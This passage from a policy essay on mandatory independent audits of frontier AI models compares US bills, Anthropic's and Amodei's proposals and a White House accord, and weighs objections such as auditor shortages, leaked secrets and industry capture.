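| New York's Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems where the city had found one | An "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation | Strong, if it re-checks audits without waiting for complaints |
| LexisNexis withdrew from a published comparison | Require audits for government contracts | Affects only companies that want those contracts |

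The model for the "auditor of auditors" is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards would need final government approval.

The payment proposals are less definite. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment supports going further, because its combination of random assignment, central payment and re-checks cut false reports by about 80%.

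Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, evaluators that would probably get more work if companies adopted the paper's recommendations. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's case for more auditing. It is less of a reason to be cautious about the proposed independence rules, because they would bind the contributors' own employers.

### The bills before Congress and Amodei's proposals

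SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed in an accord with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit is not complete.

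Three bills in Congress would go further, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. The table compares the bills with the proposals Anthropic's chief executive made in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

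| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government agencies, licensed third parties or both |
| How the government could block a model | The Commerce Secretary could stop its release | Release requires approval | Power to block dangerous models | Power to block release, training or internal use |
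| Limits on the pace of AI progress | Yes | Not directly | Not directly | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Its sponsors say it would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

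The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it could repeat a weakness of New York's hiring law, which requires audits but sets no pass mark. The government's power to block dangerous models would partly make up for this. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. At the current pace, developers could release several generations of models before those measures took effect.

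Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access". He argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single uncooperative company could put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The product record provides another reason to make audits compulsory, since vendors expecting bad results can stay out of voluntary tests.

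Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Amodei's November test, an "unacceptable risk to the public", seems considerably broader.

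The October draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This would prevent obvious bribes, but a developer might still decline to rehire an evaluator for being strict.

Massachusetts might act before Congress does. Its Senate has passed a requirement that independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill lacks it. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the two chambers have until January 5, 2027 to agree.

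### Objections to required audits

There may not be enough qualified auditors. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to answer one question about one company. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Answering one question of similar difficulty on each of these four topics at six companies would take one person about 660 weeks, or roughly 13 years.

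A team of 13 could do that in a year, although a thorough audit would ask many more questions. Recruiting the team would be harder, because developers want to hire people with the same skills, and cooling-off periods would shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms work in groups to combine their expertise, and that an accreditation programme certify auditors at several levels. These measures would take time to set up, so the White House's December deadline could lead companies to use whichever auditors are available.

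Another objection is that a passed audit may make people trust a model too much. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and their assurance levels are partly meant to prevent this. But the public may never notice the level. The summary that pymetrics gave applicants, for example, went well beyond what its auditor had certified. Regulators would therefore also need to police how companies describe their audits.

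Audits could also leak secrets, and a stolen frontier model could do far more damage than a stolen hiring algorithm. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Fewer people would then see the secrets, but the auditors would need a way to check the summaries, particularly if the company's own model wrote them.

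The hardest objection to answer is that the companies could capture the system by influencing their auditors or shaping the law. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the AI race when he called for a slowdown. Hashim (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026) argues that the October draft put Anthropic's business interests first and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI has also endorsed required audits, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

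Companies can support a good law for selfish reasons, so their support doesn't prove the law is weak. The law's terms are better evidence, especially who chooses the auditor, who can suppress a finding and who can stop a release. Hashim's criticism of the October draft is persuasive on the power to block models, and the November proposals have stronger terms.

Government evaluators, like those in the SAFE AI Act, wouldn't depend on a developer for fees. They could still grow close to the company after years in its offices, or hope to work there later. Cooling-off periods could apply to them too, and a separate body could repeat a random sample of their evaluations.
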